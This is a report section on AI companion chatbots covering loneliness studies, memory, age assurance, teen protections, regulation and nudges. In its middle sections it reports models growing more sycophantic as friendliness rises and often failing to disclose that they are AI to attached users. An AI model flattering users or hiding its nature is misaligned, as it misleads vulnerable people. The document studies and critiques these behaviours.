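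In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next, and those whose use rose tended to feel more isolated afterwards. The second link depended on a single question about isolation, and chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

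*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) matched 1,984 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" with similar users who discussed ordinary chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all. It compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum, or an equivalent date for the control groups. Replika users' posts showed 63% to 106% more language of loneliness and 28% to 52% more language of suicidal thoughts, depending on the control group. The changes were small in absolute terms. The share of posts with signs of loneliness rose by about half a percentage point more among Replika users than in the control groups.

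Matching makes the groups alike in their past posts, but it cannot account for a bereavement or break-up that causes someone despair and prompts them to use Replika. Some of the new posts may come from the Replika forums, where loneliness is a natural topic. The sample also starts in January 2023, just before Replika removed erotic roleplay, which upset many of its users.

These studies disagree mostly because they compare different things. Kirk and colleagues compared a friendly chatbot with a cold one, while Guingrich and Graziano compared a companion with word games. Both studies assigned brief daily use to people who had not necessarily wanted it. Folk and Dunn studied people who chose to use chatbots, as did Yuan and colleagues, and these people may differ from others in ways that no analysis can fully adjust for. The amount of use also differs. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial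 averaged just over five minutes a day, but Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT.

None of this research can show what companion AI does to a whole population. Trials of this kind can miss rare severe events. At an illustrative rate of 0.01% of users a week, a four-week trial of 2,000 people would have a 45% chance of including no cases. Trials can also miss effects that arise when many people use companions, because assigning one person a companion leaves that person's friends as they were. If a third of a town had AI partners, people who didn't want one might find it harder to get a date or have their calls returned, and comparing individual users would not reveal this. In addition, the trials enrolled only adults.

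### Persistent memory

*Persistent memory* carries information about a user from one conversation to later ones. Whether to include it is a separate choice from whether to offer a companion mode. A coding assistant can remember which programming language someone prefers, and a romantic character can start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

In the UK trial, memory was purely a product feature. After each conversation, another model summarized the user's circumstances, preferences and feelings, the advice the AI had given, and anything the AI had said about itself. The researchers added these summaries to the system prompt for later conversations. They gave half of the participants this version and the other half a model that had no record of earlier conversations.

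People whose AI had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 for whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 for people whose AI had none. Yet memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the AI, or on their emotional and social health. It made them see the AI as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool, by about 3 points, compared with more than 14 for a relationship-seeking manner. It also made the AI seem slightly more conscious to them. Kirk and colleagues describe memory as having a few relational effects on attachment, but mostly none.

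A friendly manner may create an illusion of memory. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with relationship-seeking models rated it 13 points higher for remembering them than the others did. If so, a company that turned off memory to prevent attachment would be removing a less important cause than the friendly manner.

I would not extend this result to real products without more evidence. Four weeks of short chats on set topics produce far less material than a year of confiding in a companion. A long record could also keep people on a service even if it didn't make conversations more enjoyable, because leaving would mean starting again without it.

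The trial's outcomes did not address how memory affects flattery. Li and colleagues raised the concern that an assistant learns which explanations a user likes and keeps supplying them. Kirk and colleagues did find a link between friendliness and flattery in the trial's preparatory tests. When they increased the friendliness setting from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's score for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Testing whether stored summaries have a similar effect would require a separate experiment that keeps the model and questions the same and only switches memory on or off.

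In the meantime, a company could keep practical facts about a user, such as an allergy, and let intimate disclosures expire unless the user chooses to save them.

### How well behaviour norms restrain a model

If most companionship happens with general assistants, it matters a lot how those assistants behave when a user becomes attached. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, tested this using a code they wrote with input from psychologists and people who work on online safety. Under the code, models should be open about not being human, protect users' relationships with other people, and not prolong conversations for their own sake. The team gave 26 models 969 opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations, about two-thirds of them reworded, and used another AI model to judge the replies against nine specific rules. This required 3,147 checks, because one message could lead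 a model to break several rules.

The results show that companies can train models to behave much better in this respect. Grok-3 broke the rules in 67.3% of checks, the highest rate of any model. Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, had the lowest rate, at 13.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra had the second lowest, at 19.2%, and Anthropic's Claude-Opus-5.5 was at 28.6%. The open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen stayed at around 60%.

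The models did worst on the rule that matters most for someone who treats an assistant as a partner, which is to make clear that it is an AI when a user shows signs of taking it for a real person. Grok-4.7 broke this rule in 53.1% of checks and GPT-6-Astra in 58.9%. Claude-Opus-5.5 did 16.3 percentage points worse on it than its predecessor, though it improved on some other rules. Longer conversations also produced more failures. Grok-4.7 broke at least one rule for 32% of single messages and in 39% of conversations of two to five turns, although more replies give a model more chances to fail.

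Huang and colleagues chose messages that had led older models to break a rule, so these percentages are not rates for everyday use. Some violations are trivial, such as saying "we" as if the AI were human, and a violation is not proof that anyone was harmed.

The code's rules are defaults that an informed adult may override, for instance by asking for roleplay. This leaves a gap for companion modes, because a model could follow the code perfectly and still play a devoted girlfriend every night for a year. The full code also includes some rules for the product, such as avoiding excessive notifications and supporting time limits, but the benchmark omits them because nobody can judge them from a single reply. The company that runs the app decides whether to invite such roleplay and whether the girlfriend may send notifications.

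### OpenAI's adult mode and xAI's companions

OpenAI has struggled with one such decision. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which TechSpot reports would let verified adults create erotica. In this report's terms, it was a new access tier with its own permitted content. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that the launch would include erotic text but not images, voice or video. Altman had not warned staff before the announcement, which came a few hours after the company introduced a new advisory board on well-being and AI.

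OpenAI briefed that board in January 2026, and its members reportedly objected unanimously. They argued that AI erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". According to The Decoder, OpenAI had already told the board that it intended to go ahead. Employees raised concerns about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and the displacement of real relationships. The age check had also reportedly misclassified about 12% of minors as adults at times.

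The mode's launch slipped from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, Parameter reports. In early March OpenAI postponed it indefinitely but insisted it was still coming. Later that month, The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had shelved it. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date, and the usual restrictions on erotic content still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). For users it identifies as under 18, OpenAI also withholds romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings, according to Constantin's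 *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

The episode gives limited support to the premise that companies will use the controls they have. OpenAI did hold the feature back, but it kept planning the launch for weeks after its advisers objected, and it attributed the March postponement partly to wanting to concentrate on other products. Postponing before launch was still sensible. If attachment grows with use, holding back a romantic feature before launch does little harm to anyone, whereas withdrawing it later means taking a partner away from people who have become attached to it.

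xAI made the opposite choice. In July 2025 it added animated companions to its Grok app, including Ani, a flirtatious character in the style of Japanese animation. The company with the best-behaved model in the EUDAIMONIA test is thus also one that has marketed a romantic character. There is no contradiction in this. Huang and colleagues tested how the models reply by default, and their result says little about how Grok behaves when a system prompt tells it to be Ani.

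### The case for letting adults choose

Altman defended the adult mode by saying, "We are not the elected moral police of the world." A serious argument supports this view. Adults are allowed to read romance novels, watch pornography, gamble and drink, and a private conversation with a machine does less obvious harm to others than some of these. A company that refuses erotic or romantic roleplay to every adult therefore imposes its own taste on people who have done nothing wrong.

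Some people also say companions help them. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes research by Julian De Freitas in which AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 users of companion apps, many of whom valued a listener who was always available and never judged them. One had lost a partner and set up a character to resemble that person. Others said practice with the AI had made them more confident with people, though some described withdrawing from others or relying on the AI too much.

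One reply is that a free choice made in the first week may be a poor guide to what someone will want later. In the UK trial, the friendly models' advantage was greatest at the first session, and the improvement in mood after each conversation shrank over the month. The company also profits from users' attachment, which gives it a reason to encourage use that might be unhealthy. Altman reportedly suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

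I think these replies justify limits on how companies promote companions, but not a ban for adults. We don't expect novels to improve their readers' psychosocial health, and the trials found no harm on average over three or four weeks. Their results count against selling companions as a remedy for loneliness. They also favour requiring adults to opt in to the mode, and not having the character send messages begging them to come back.

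The average results are least reassuring about the people most likely to request a companion mode. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. The study drew on conversations from more than 1,000 Character.AI users, according to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026). Since these people chose to seek support, their low well-being may have come first. If OpenAI ever offers its adult mode, a waiting list could help show whether it did. OpenAI could give immediate access to a random half of the verified adults who request the mode, make the rest wait six months, and compare the two groups' well-being before the second group gets access.

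## Age checks, teen accounts and parental controls

A company needs to know which of its users are teenagers to keep them out of an adult mode or to apply protections meant for them. *Age assurance* covers every method of establishing a user's age, and companies have five main options.

| Method | How it works | Accuracy | Cost to privacy | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user types in an age or ticks a box | Poor, since anyone can lie | Almost none | Nobody |
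| Age prediction | A model infers age from account data and patterns of use | Errs in both directions and needs time to gather data | The company profiles every account, including adults' | Adults with a teenager's habits |
| Facial estimation | Software estimates age from a selfie | Good for a forty-year-old, much weaker around 18 | The user hands over an image of their face | Adults who look young |
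| Document check | A contractor reads an ID and compares it with a selfie | The best of the five | The user reveals a legal identity | Adults without ID |
| Device or app-store signal | A parent enters the child's age once, and apps receive a flag | Depends on parents setting it up | Little new data for each app | Children whose parents never set it up |

More accurate age checks usually intrude more on privacy. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the US think tank ITIF, describes self-declaration as easy to falsify but minimally invasive, and ID checks as more accurate but harder on people who lack documents or want to stay anonymous. It describes AI age estimation as less intrusive than ID checks, and cites a figure from Yoti, a large provider of facial age estimation, of 99.3% success for users aged 13 to 17. That figure means little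 without the age cut-off used. If the software demands further proof from everyone who looks under 25, it will stop nearly every 17-year-old, but also many 21-year-olds. If the cut-off is 18, a 17-year-old who looks 19 will get through.

### How ChatGPT sorts teenagers from adults

OpenAI first asks users their age, then uses age prediction, and reserves selfies and documents for appeals. Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside review, describes the teen version as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, with no separate app or model. The teen version is therefore mostly a product lever, although it also switches on the Model Spec's behaviour norms for under-18s.

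In January 2026, OpenAI began using age prediction for people who claim to be adults. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the account's age, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that someone talks about. The prediction can change, so an account that has had the adult version for months may move to the teen version. The user keeps the account and receives an email and a prompt to verify their age.

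An adult placed in the teen version by mistake can appeal through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI says it never receives the images, only a date of birth or an age prediction. That is more information than the yes-or-no answer described in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, which collected complaints from adults stuck in the teen version. One threatened to cancel a subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account after its user verifies their age. An adult who dislikes being profiled can therefore stop it only by submitting a selfie or an ID, and only if verification is available for that account.

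ChatGPT's parental controls apply only if the teenager agrees to link accounts with a parent. Either of them can send the invitation. A linked parent can set Quiet Hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, a parent can also switch off voice, memory, image generation and the use of the teenager's chats for training. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI alerts them if its systems detect signs of suicide, self-harm, violence or, since September 2026, an eating disorder. A teenager can end the link at any time, and the parent gets a notice. Teenagers without a linked parent still get the teen version, but nobody gets alerts about them.

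These controls work only if the teenager uses the account they apply to. Consumer Reports points out that a child can open a second account with another email address or use ChatGPT without logging in.

### The arithmetic of two kinds of error

The 12% error rate reported during the dispute over adult mode affects a great many teenagers. The Decoder sets it against roughly 100 million minors who use ChatGPT each week:

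100,000,000 × 0.12 = 12,000,000 minors treated as adults.

The 12% figure may be out of date, and the rate probably varies widely among teenagers. A thirteen-year-old who asks about seventh-grade homework is presumably easier to identify as a minor than a seventeen-year-old with a job.

As with any classifier, a lower threshold would miss fewer minors but flag more adults. Suppose that OpenAI has 900 million adult users a week and wrongly flags 3% of them (both figures are illustrative):

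900,000,000 × 0.03 = 27,000,000 adults treated as minors.

The teen version would then hold 88 million minors and 27 million adults, so nearly one in four of its users would be adults placed there by mistake. If a lower threshold halved the share of minors missed, to 6%, and doubled the share of adults flagged, also to 6%, another 6 million minors would get the teen protections and another 27 million adults would lose the adult version, or 4.5 adults for each minor. The change is worth making if leaving one minor unprotected is more than 4.5 times as bad as inconveniencing one adult.

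The harm from each error depends on how much the two versions differ. If the adult version adds little beyond advertising and franker answers, a minor mistaken for an adult loses some protection, but not much. If it includes erotica, the same 12% error rate is much harder to defend. A company can therefore use age prediction when the differences are modest and require stronger proof of age for features it wants to keep from children.

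Adults wrongly placed in the teen version complain to OpenAI or on Reddit, but a fifteen-year-old placed in the adult version has no reason to report the mistake. A company that adjusts its threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to miss more minors.

### The Common Sense Media test

The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the most detailed outside test of the system. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children and technology. Its testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half in the weeks before OpenAI launched the teen version on August 18 and half afterwards. They posed as users aged 13 to 17 and used some accounts registered to 19-year-olds. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now.

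The institute reports that ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in the test set and generally gave no self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. Clinicians who reviewed the replies found much of the content sound. In one exchange, ChatGPT refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum calorie target, recognised signs of physical danger, and repeatedly told her to talk to her mother and see a paediatrician.

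The limits on friendliness were weaker. ChatGPT turned down a tester who confessed to a crush, but it played along when another asked, "Are you cheating on me?" It refused to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, but narrated it in the next sentence. The settings may not help. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that teenagers can turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, the kind of manner that increased adults' attachment in the UK trial.

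#### Alerts that never came

To find out what triggers a parental alert, testers set up more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account, and posed as four teenagers in crisis. No parent account received an alert, though the conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. One of the teenagers was a suicidal 14-year-old who asked outright for a plan to end her life, and another was a 16-year-old who purged up to twice a day and described how she hid it.

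The institute's longer tests, which ran for weeks, produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours late and the other three days late. The two after the launch came within an hour, but neither gave the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated as the crisis talk continued. The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history, so a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework might disclose a crisis without triggering an alert.

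OpenAI disputes the test. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. OpenAI had told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, but added this to its help page only after reviewing the draft. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked that long and others had not, but it does not say how many.

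That missing number matters because, if six accounts had passed the mark, getting no alerts would still be statistically compatible with a system that responds to almost 40% of such conversations, though such a system would still miss most explicit talk of suicide. The institute's theory about history is also unproven, since the accounts that did produce alerts had both long histories and long-established links. Testers could separate the two by linking an account, using it only for homework for a month, and then disclosing a crisis. But OpenAI's explanation doesn't entirely excuse the lack of alerts, because a worried parent may well link the accounts on the same evening that something seems wrong. Until the help page changed, that parent had no way of knowing about the delay.

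More sensitive alerts would not help every child. The suicidal 14-year-old in the test lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him.

#### Missed referrals

Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental-health prompts should get a crisis resource in response. Testers sent these prompts before and after the launch from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

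| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed slightly more than one in four warranted referrals. It had done little better before, as the share it made fell only from 77% to 74%, or about six prompts. Hotline referrals fell by more, about twenty prompts, but the change varied widely by topic. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for drug use. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists judged that none of them needed one.

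These figures can't show that the teen settings caused the changes, because OpenAI may also have altered the underlying model between July and September. The institute acknowledges this, and adds that it didn't measure how often its raters agreed with one another. OpenAI told Axios that its own, much larger data showed more hotline resources reaching under-18s over the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). That is compatible with the institute's result, because OpenAI could show more hotlines in total and still leave them out of a quarter of the conversations that need them.

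#### Adult accounts and easy exits

For seven days, testers posed as young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, sometimes stating outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

According to Fried, OpenAI says it deliberately waits for several signals and may take up to two weeks, during which the user gets some extra protection. A seven-day test therefore can't show that the accounts would never have moved. There is also a reason to wait, since a single remark may be a joke or a line from a story. Still, the testers saw no sign of the interim protection, and two weeks is a long time for a thirteen-year-old who has already told the chatbot their age. When a user says they are a teenager, a company could instead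 apply the teen rules immediately to only that conversation, while the slower system decides about the account.

Two of the parental controls were easy to bypass. During Study Hours, a teenager can get ordinary ChatGPT by deleting the "@study" tag from a message. When the tag was deleted, ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI says this is intentional and that it chose flexibility after consulting teenagers and education experts. Quiet Hours are meant to lock teenagers out, but they can get around this by changing the phone's time zone. In homework tests with the tutoring mode switched off, a reminder to use it appeared 91% of the time, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, up from about 80% of them before the launch.

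Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies, according to ABC News, and it advised OpenAI on the original parental controls. The institute says it has full editorial independence. If anything, the funding would make a gentler verdict more likely, although campaign groups also benefit from alarming findings. The institute's evidence that the controls are easy to exit is strong, because anyone can reproduce it, but its evidence on why the alerts failed is weaker.

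### Four companion apps in Australia

OpenAI's age check is open to criticism, but Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found weaker checks at four smaller companies that offer AI companions. In October 2025 it required Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they had protected children over the previous three months. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* concludes that none had robust age assurance. They relied on users' stated ages or on app-store ratings, and Apple's store checked ages only when a parent had turned on parental controls.

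| Service | What eSafety found | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Had a separate under-18 version but no robust way to tell who belonged in it | Introduced age assurance in Australia in early 2026 and ended open-ended chat for minors there |
| Nomi | No staff dedicated to safety, and no referral to help when users mentioned self-harm | Promised further age assurance and improved its detection of self-harm material |
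| Chai | Took no action against users it found to be under age, and gave no referral to help | Ended free access in Australia and began redirecting some harmful prompts |
| Chub AI | No staff dedicated to safety, and no detection of self-harm in users' messages | Blocked Australian users |

Chub AI had earlier blocked only its explicit characters in Australia, and advised users who searched for them to use a VPN, which disguises a user's location. A VPN presumably gets around the full block too. Chai's paywall works as a crude age check because children are less likely than adults to have a payment card, but it also keeps out adults who won't pay.

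It is unclear how much of this the regulator caused. Chub AI's block began on October 1, two weeks before the formal notices, and new legal duties were coming anyway. eSafety does not claim that the changes reduced harm to children, and it reports no measurements of whether they did.

In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion app, but only 8%, or about 200,000 children nationally, had used a companion app. Of those who had used either, 54% had done so for what eSafety calls companion-type purposes. This category is broad and includes asking for advice about physical health, but 22% had chatted about their feelings or challenges in their lives. Rules that cover only companion apps would miss most of these conversations.

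### What the law now requires of products

Australia's current rules took effect on March 9, 2026. eSafety explains in *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* that a company whose companion chatbot can produce sexually explicit, very violent or self-harm material must confirm that a user is at least 18 before giving access to that material. It adds that the company can avoid the age check by making sure the chatbot never generates such material. The company can therefore either use a filter or better-trained model for all users, or check the ages of those who want the material.

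The rules do not prescribe a method. eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026) states that services need not ask for government ID or pass information about users to the government. The regulator pursues systemic failures rather than individual cases in which a child gets through, and AI chatbots are among its first enforcement priorities. A company that defies a direction to comply faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

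In November 2026 Australia's parliament went further and passed a general duty of care for online services. The duty includes specific obligations to protect under-18s and, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*, applies to AI chatbots. Before the law passed, the lower house added an amendment about chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the amendment does not forbid children to use chatbots. Unlike the March rules, which cover kinds of content that a filter can recognise in a single reply, the amendment covers a relationship that builds up over many replies.

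US law varies by state. California's SB 243, as ITIF summarises it, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. The companies must also report the number of referrals each year and remind minors every three hours to take a break. ITIF lists eight other states with similar approaches to suicidal users, including New York, Oregon and Washington. A stricter proposal in Congress, the GUARD Act, would require companion services to verify every user's age and bar anyone under 18. California's governor vetoed a comparable ban.

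### The case against age checks and bans

ITIF opposes both universal age checks and bans. Checking everyone's age to find the minority who are children makes all adults give up some privacy or convenience, and shuts out those who can't or won't prove their age. In the United States, it may also violate the constitutional right to free speech. Age prediction partly solves this, because most adults never have to prove their age. But the burden would still fall on the 27 million adults in the calculation above, and the system would constantly profile people who have done nothing to invite it.

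ITIF also objects that nobody can say exactly which conversations to keep from children. A rule against sexual conversations might block a question about sexual orientation, and companies that fear lawsuits will probably block too much. This is a serious risk with filters, but ChatGPT's teen version seems to have avoided the worst of it. The institute found the chatbot's advice on coming out, puberty and family conflict generally suitable for the testers' stated ages.

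Bans also take away a source of mental-health advice that some teenagers rely on. ITIF cites research in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for such advice, and notes that more than half of rural America lacks enough mental-health professionals. How much a ban would harm these teenagers depends on how good the advice is. A service that misses a quarter of warranted referrals is a poor substitute for a clinic, but it may still be better than nothing when clinics are closed.

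The biggest problem with a ban is enforcement. If OpenAI followed the institute's request and removed everyone who admits to being under 18, many teenagers would claim to be 19. On the institute's own evidence, they could then use the adult version for at least a week without the protections that worked. The institute proposes treating every user as a minor until they prove otherwise, but that would burden hundreds of millions of adults with age checks, which ITIF objects to.

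ITIF would rather have devices carry a "child flag". A parent would enter the child's age once, when setting up a phone, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child from that content. Adults would not have to prove their age, and chatbots would not have to collect face scans or IDs. However, the flag is optional, so it protects only children whose parents set it, and only on devices those parents control. The parental controls that ITIF prefers have the same gap. ITIF acknowledges that some parents do not have their children's best interests at heart, and argues for this reason against giving parents logs of their children's chats.

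The flag and age prediction would work better together. A flag could immediately identify the children who have one, so age prediction, which is slower and less reliable, would be needed only for the rest.

### After the eighteenth birthday

Even a perfect age gate only postpones harm unless people are more resilient when they reach the minimum age or some lose interest while they wait. Suppose a million teenagers want an AI romantic companion, and 1% of new users come to serious harm in their first year, whatever their age. If they all start at 16, 10,000 are harmed, and a gate that makes them wait until 18 delays the same number of harms by two years. If the risk at 18 were instead 0.6% and a tenth of them never started, the total would fall to 5,400.

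Starting later does reduce harm that builds up with each year of use, since someone who starts two years later has two fewer years of exposure by any given age. Age may also matter in itself. The Youth AI Safety Institute argues that teenagers are still learning to cope with disagreement and disappointment, and that an AI companion that is never tired or hurt gives them no practice. This is plausible, but the companion trials discussed earlier enrolled only adults, so they can't show how much safer an 18-year-old is than a 16-year-old.

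The age gate does nothing for adults, who make up most of the users. If 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are minors, and each is five times as likely to come to harm as an adult, minors account for 31% of the cases. Protecting all of them perfectly would still leave the other 69%. This is another example of Rose's point about high-risk groups, and a reason to consider whether adults should have each teen protection too. Reliable crisis referrals make sense for adults, for example, although parental alerts do not.

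OpenAI could measure some of this without an experiment. Once a verified date of birth shows that a user has turned 18, the account leaves the teen version. The company could compare users' hours of use, late-night sessions and signs of distress in the weeks before and after that birthday. People change little in two weeks, so a sudden jump would probably come from the change in the product. These data would be easier to collect than most data on this question, but they would show only the immediate effect of lifting the protections, and birthdays sometimes coincide with other changes, such as leaving school.

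A company could make the switch to an adult account less abrupt by leaving the content filter and the limits on romantic roleplay in place when a user turns 18, and letting the user turn them off one at a time.

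## Defaults, friction and break reminders

A filter that stays on after a user turns eighteen until they turn it off is a *default*, the setting that applies when someone chooses nothing. Defaults are one form of *choice architecture*, which means presenting choices in a way that influences what people choose. Economists and psychologists call the mild forms, which leave every option open, *nudges*. Nudges seem well suited to harms that come from how long and how often people use a chatbot, because no single reply causes these harms and a company can hardly ban adults from talking too much. They are also cheap to implement and annoy few people, which may be why companies and legislators have adopted them without waiting for good evidence that they work.

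### From reminders to hard limits

The four main controls, from the one that leaves users the most choice to the one that leaves the least, are:

| Control | Example in a chatbot | What the user does to carry on | How it is supposed to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | A note says that two hours have passed | Ignores it | Information |
| Default | A companion's notifications start switched off | Changes a setting once | Inertia |
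| Friction | The next reply comes after a 30-second pause | Waits, every time | Interrupted habit |
| Hard limit | The chat closes until morning | Nothing works | The option is gone |

People tend to keep default settings partly because finding the right menu takes effort, and partly because they take the existing setting as a recommendation. Friction gives someone who opened an app without thinking a moment to notice and decide whether to continue. Reminders are based on the assumption that people lack a fact, such as the time, and would act on it if they had it. A hard limit doesn't depend on this assumption, but it also stops people who have a good reason to continue.

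A default is a hard limit for a user who can't change it. California's Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, will require companion chatbots that admit children to start with persistent memory and push notifications off, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). The California Senate's *A Victory for Children* also includes time limits among these default settings and explains that only a parent can change them.

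### What nudges achieve in general

Researchers usually express the effect of a nudge as *d*:

d = (average with the nudge − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect size (d) of 0.68. If outcomes follow a bell curve, about 75% of people given the default would score above the average person without it. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 400 results for nudges of all kinds and found an average d of 0.43.

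Both averages are probably too high, because journals prefer striking results and many failed nudges never get published. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the second set of results with methods that estimate how much is missing. The average fell to 0.04, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14, which would reduce the 75% in the example above to 52%. Effects varied a lot between studies, so some nudges may work well, but a company can't assume that its own is one of them.

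*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids the problem of unpublished studies by covering every trial run by two large US "nudge units", teams that test such measures for governments. Across 126 trials and 23 million people, the nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The units mostly sent letters, emails and reminders and seldom changed a default, so the 1.4-point figure is a better guide to reminders than to defaults.

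### Time limits on phones

Three experiments on phone use come closer to the problem of excessive chatbot use. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some of about 2,000 US adults an app that let them set optional daily time limits on their own phones. A new limit took effect the next day, and some participants could override it only after a wait, or not at all. Participants who could set limits spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on social media, browsers and YouTube, a drop of roughly 15% that lasted through the 12-week experiment.

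The app "one sec" adds friction to opening apps such as Instagram. It makes users wait for a breath, tells them how often they have recently tried to open the app, and offers to close it again. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) followed 280 of its users for six weeks in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*. The users backed out of 36% of attempts, and by the sixth week they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first. This part of the study had no control group, and all the participants had sought out an app to limit their use. In a separate online experiment, the researchers tested the design's features separately. The button for backing out had the largest effect and the delay also helped, but the message asking people to reflect had no clear effect.

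TikTok asks teenagers for a passcode to continue once they have used the app for 60 minutes in a day. *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024, NPR) describes badly redacted court filings from Kentucky about this prompt. According to the filings, TikTok's own test found that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The filings also say that the company listed better press coverage among its measures of success, and that one project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent.

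The small average fall of 1.5 minutes (1.4%) could mean either that everyone stopped slightly sooner, or that one teenager in twenty stopped half an hour sooner and the rest ignored the prompt. The second result would be worth having. Outsiders cannot tell which happened if a company publishes only the average, or nothing.

### What carries over to chatbots

The evidence on defaults is the most likely to apply to chatbots, because many chatbot settings resemble the ones studied. People choose once, or never, whether a companion chatbot may send notifications or whether to keep memory on where it is on by default. Time spent chatting is different, because a user decides dozens of times an evening whether to send another message, and a menu setting can't settle that in advance.

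Friction when opening an app probably carries over less well to chatbots. People often open Instagram with nothing in mind, but someone who opens a chatbot usually has a question, so a ten-second pause only delays the answer. Companion apps might be closer to social media, but even that is uncertain. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that in a follow-up four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

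*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested several kinds of friction inside conversations during short writing tasks. Participants wanted different things at different stages, so an obstacle that helps when someone is developing ideas may get in the way when they are looking something up. Fixed obstacles sometimes only frustrated people.

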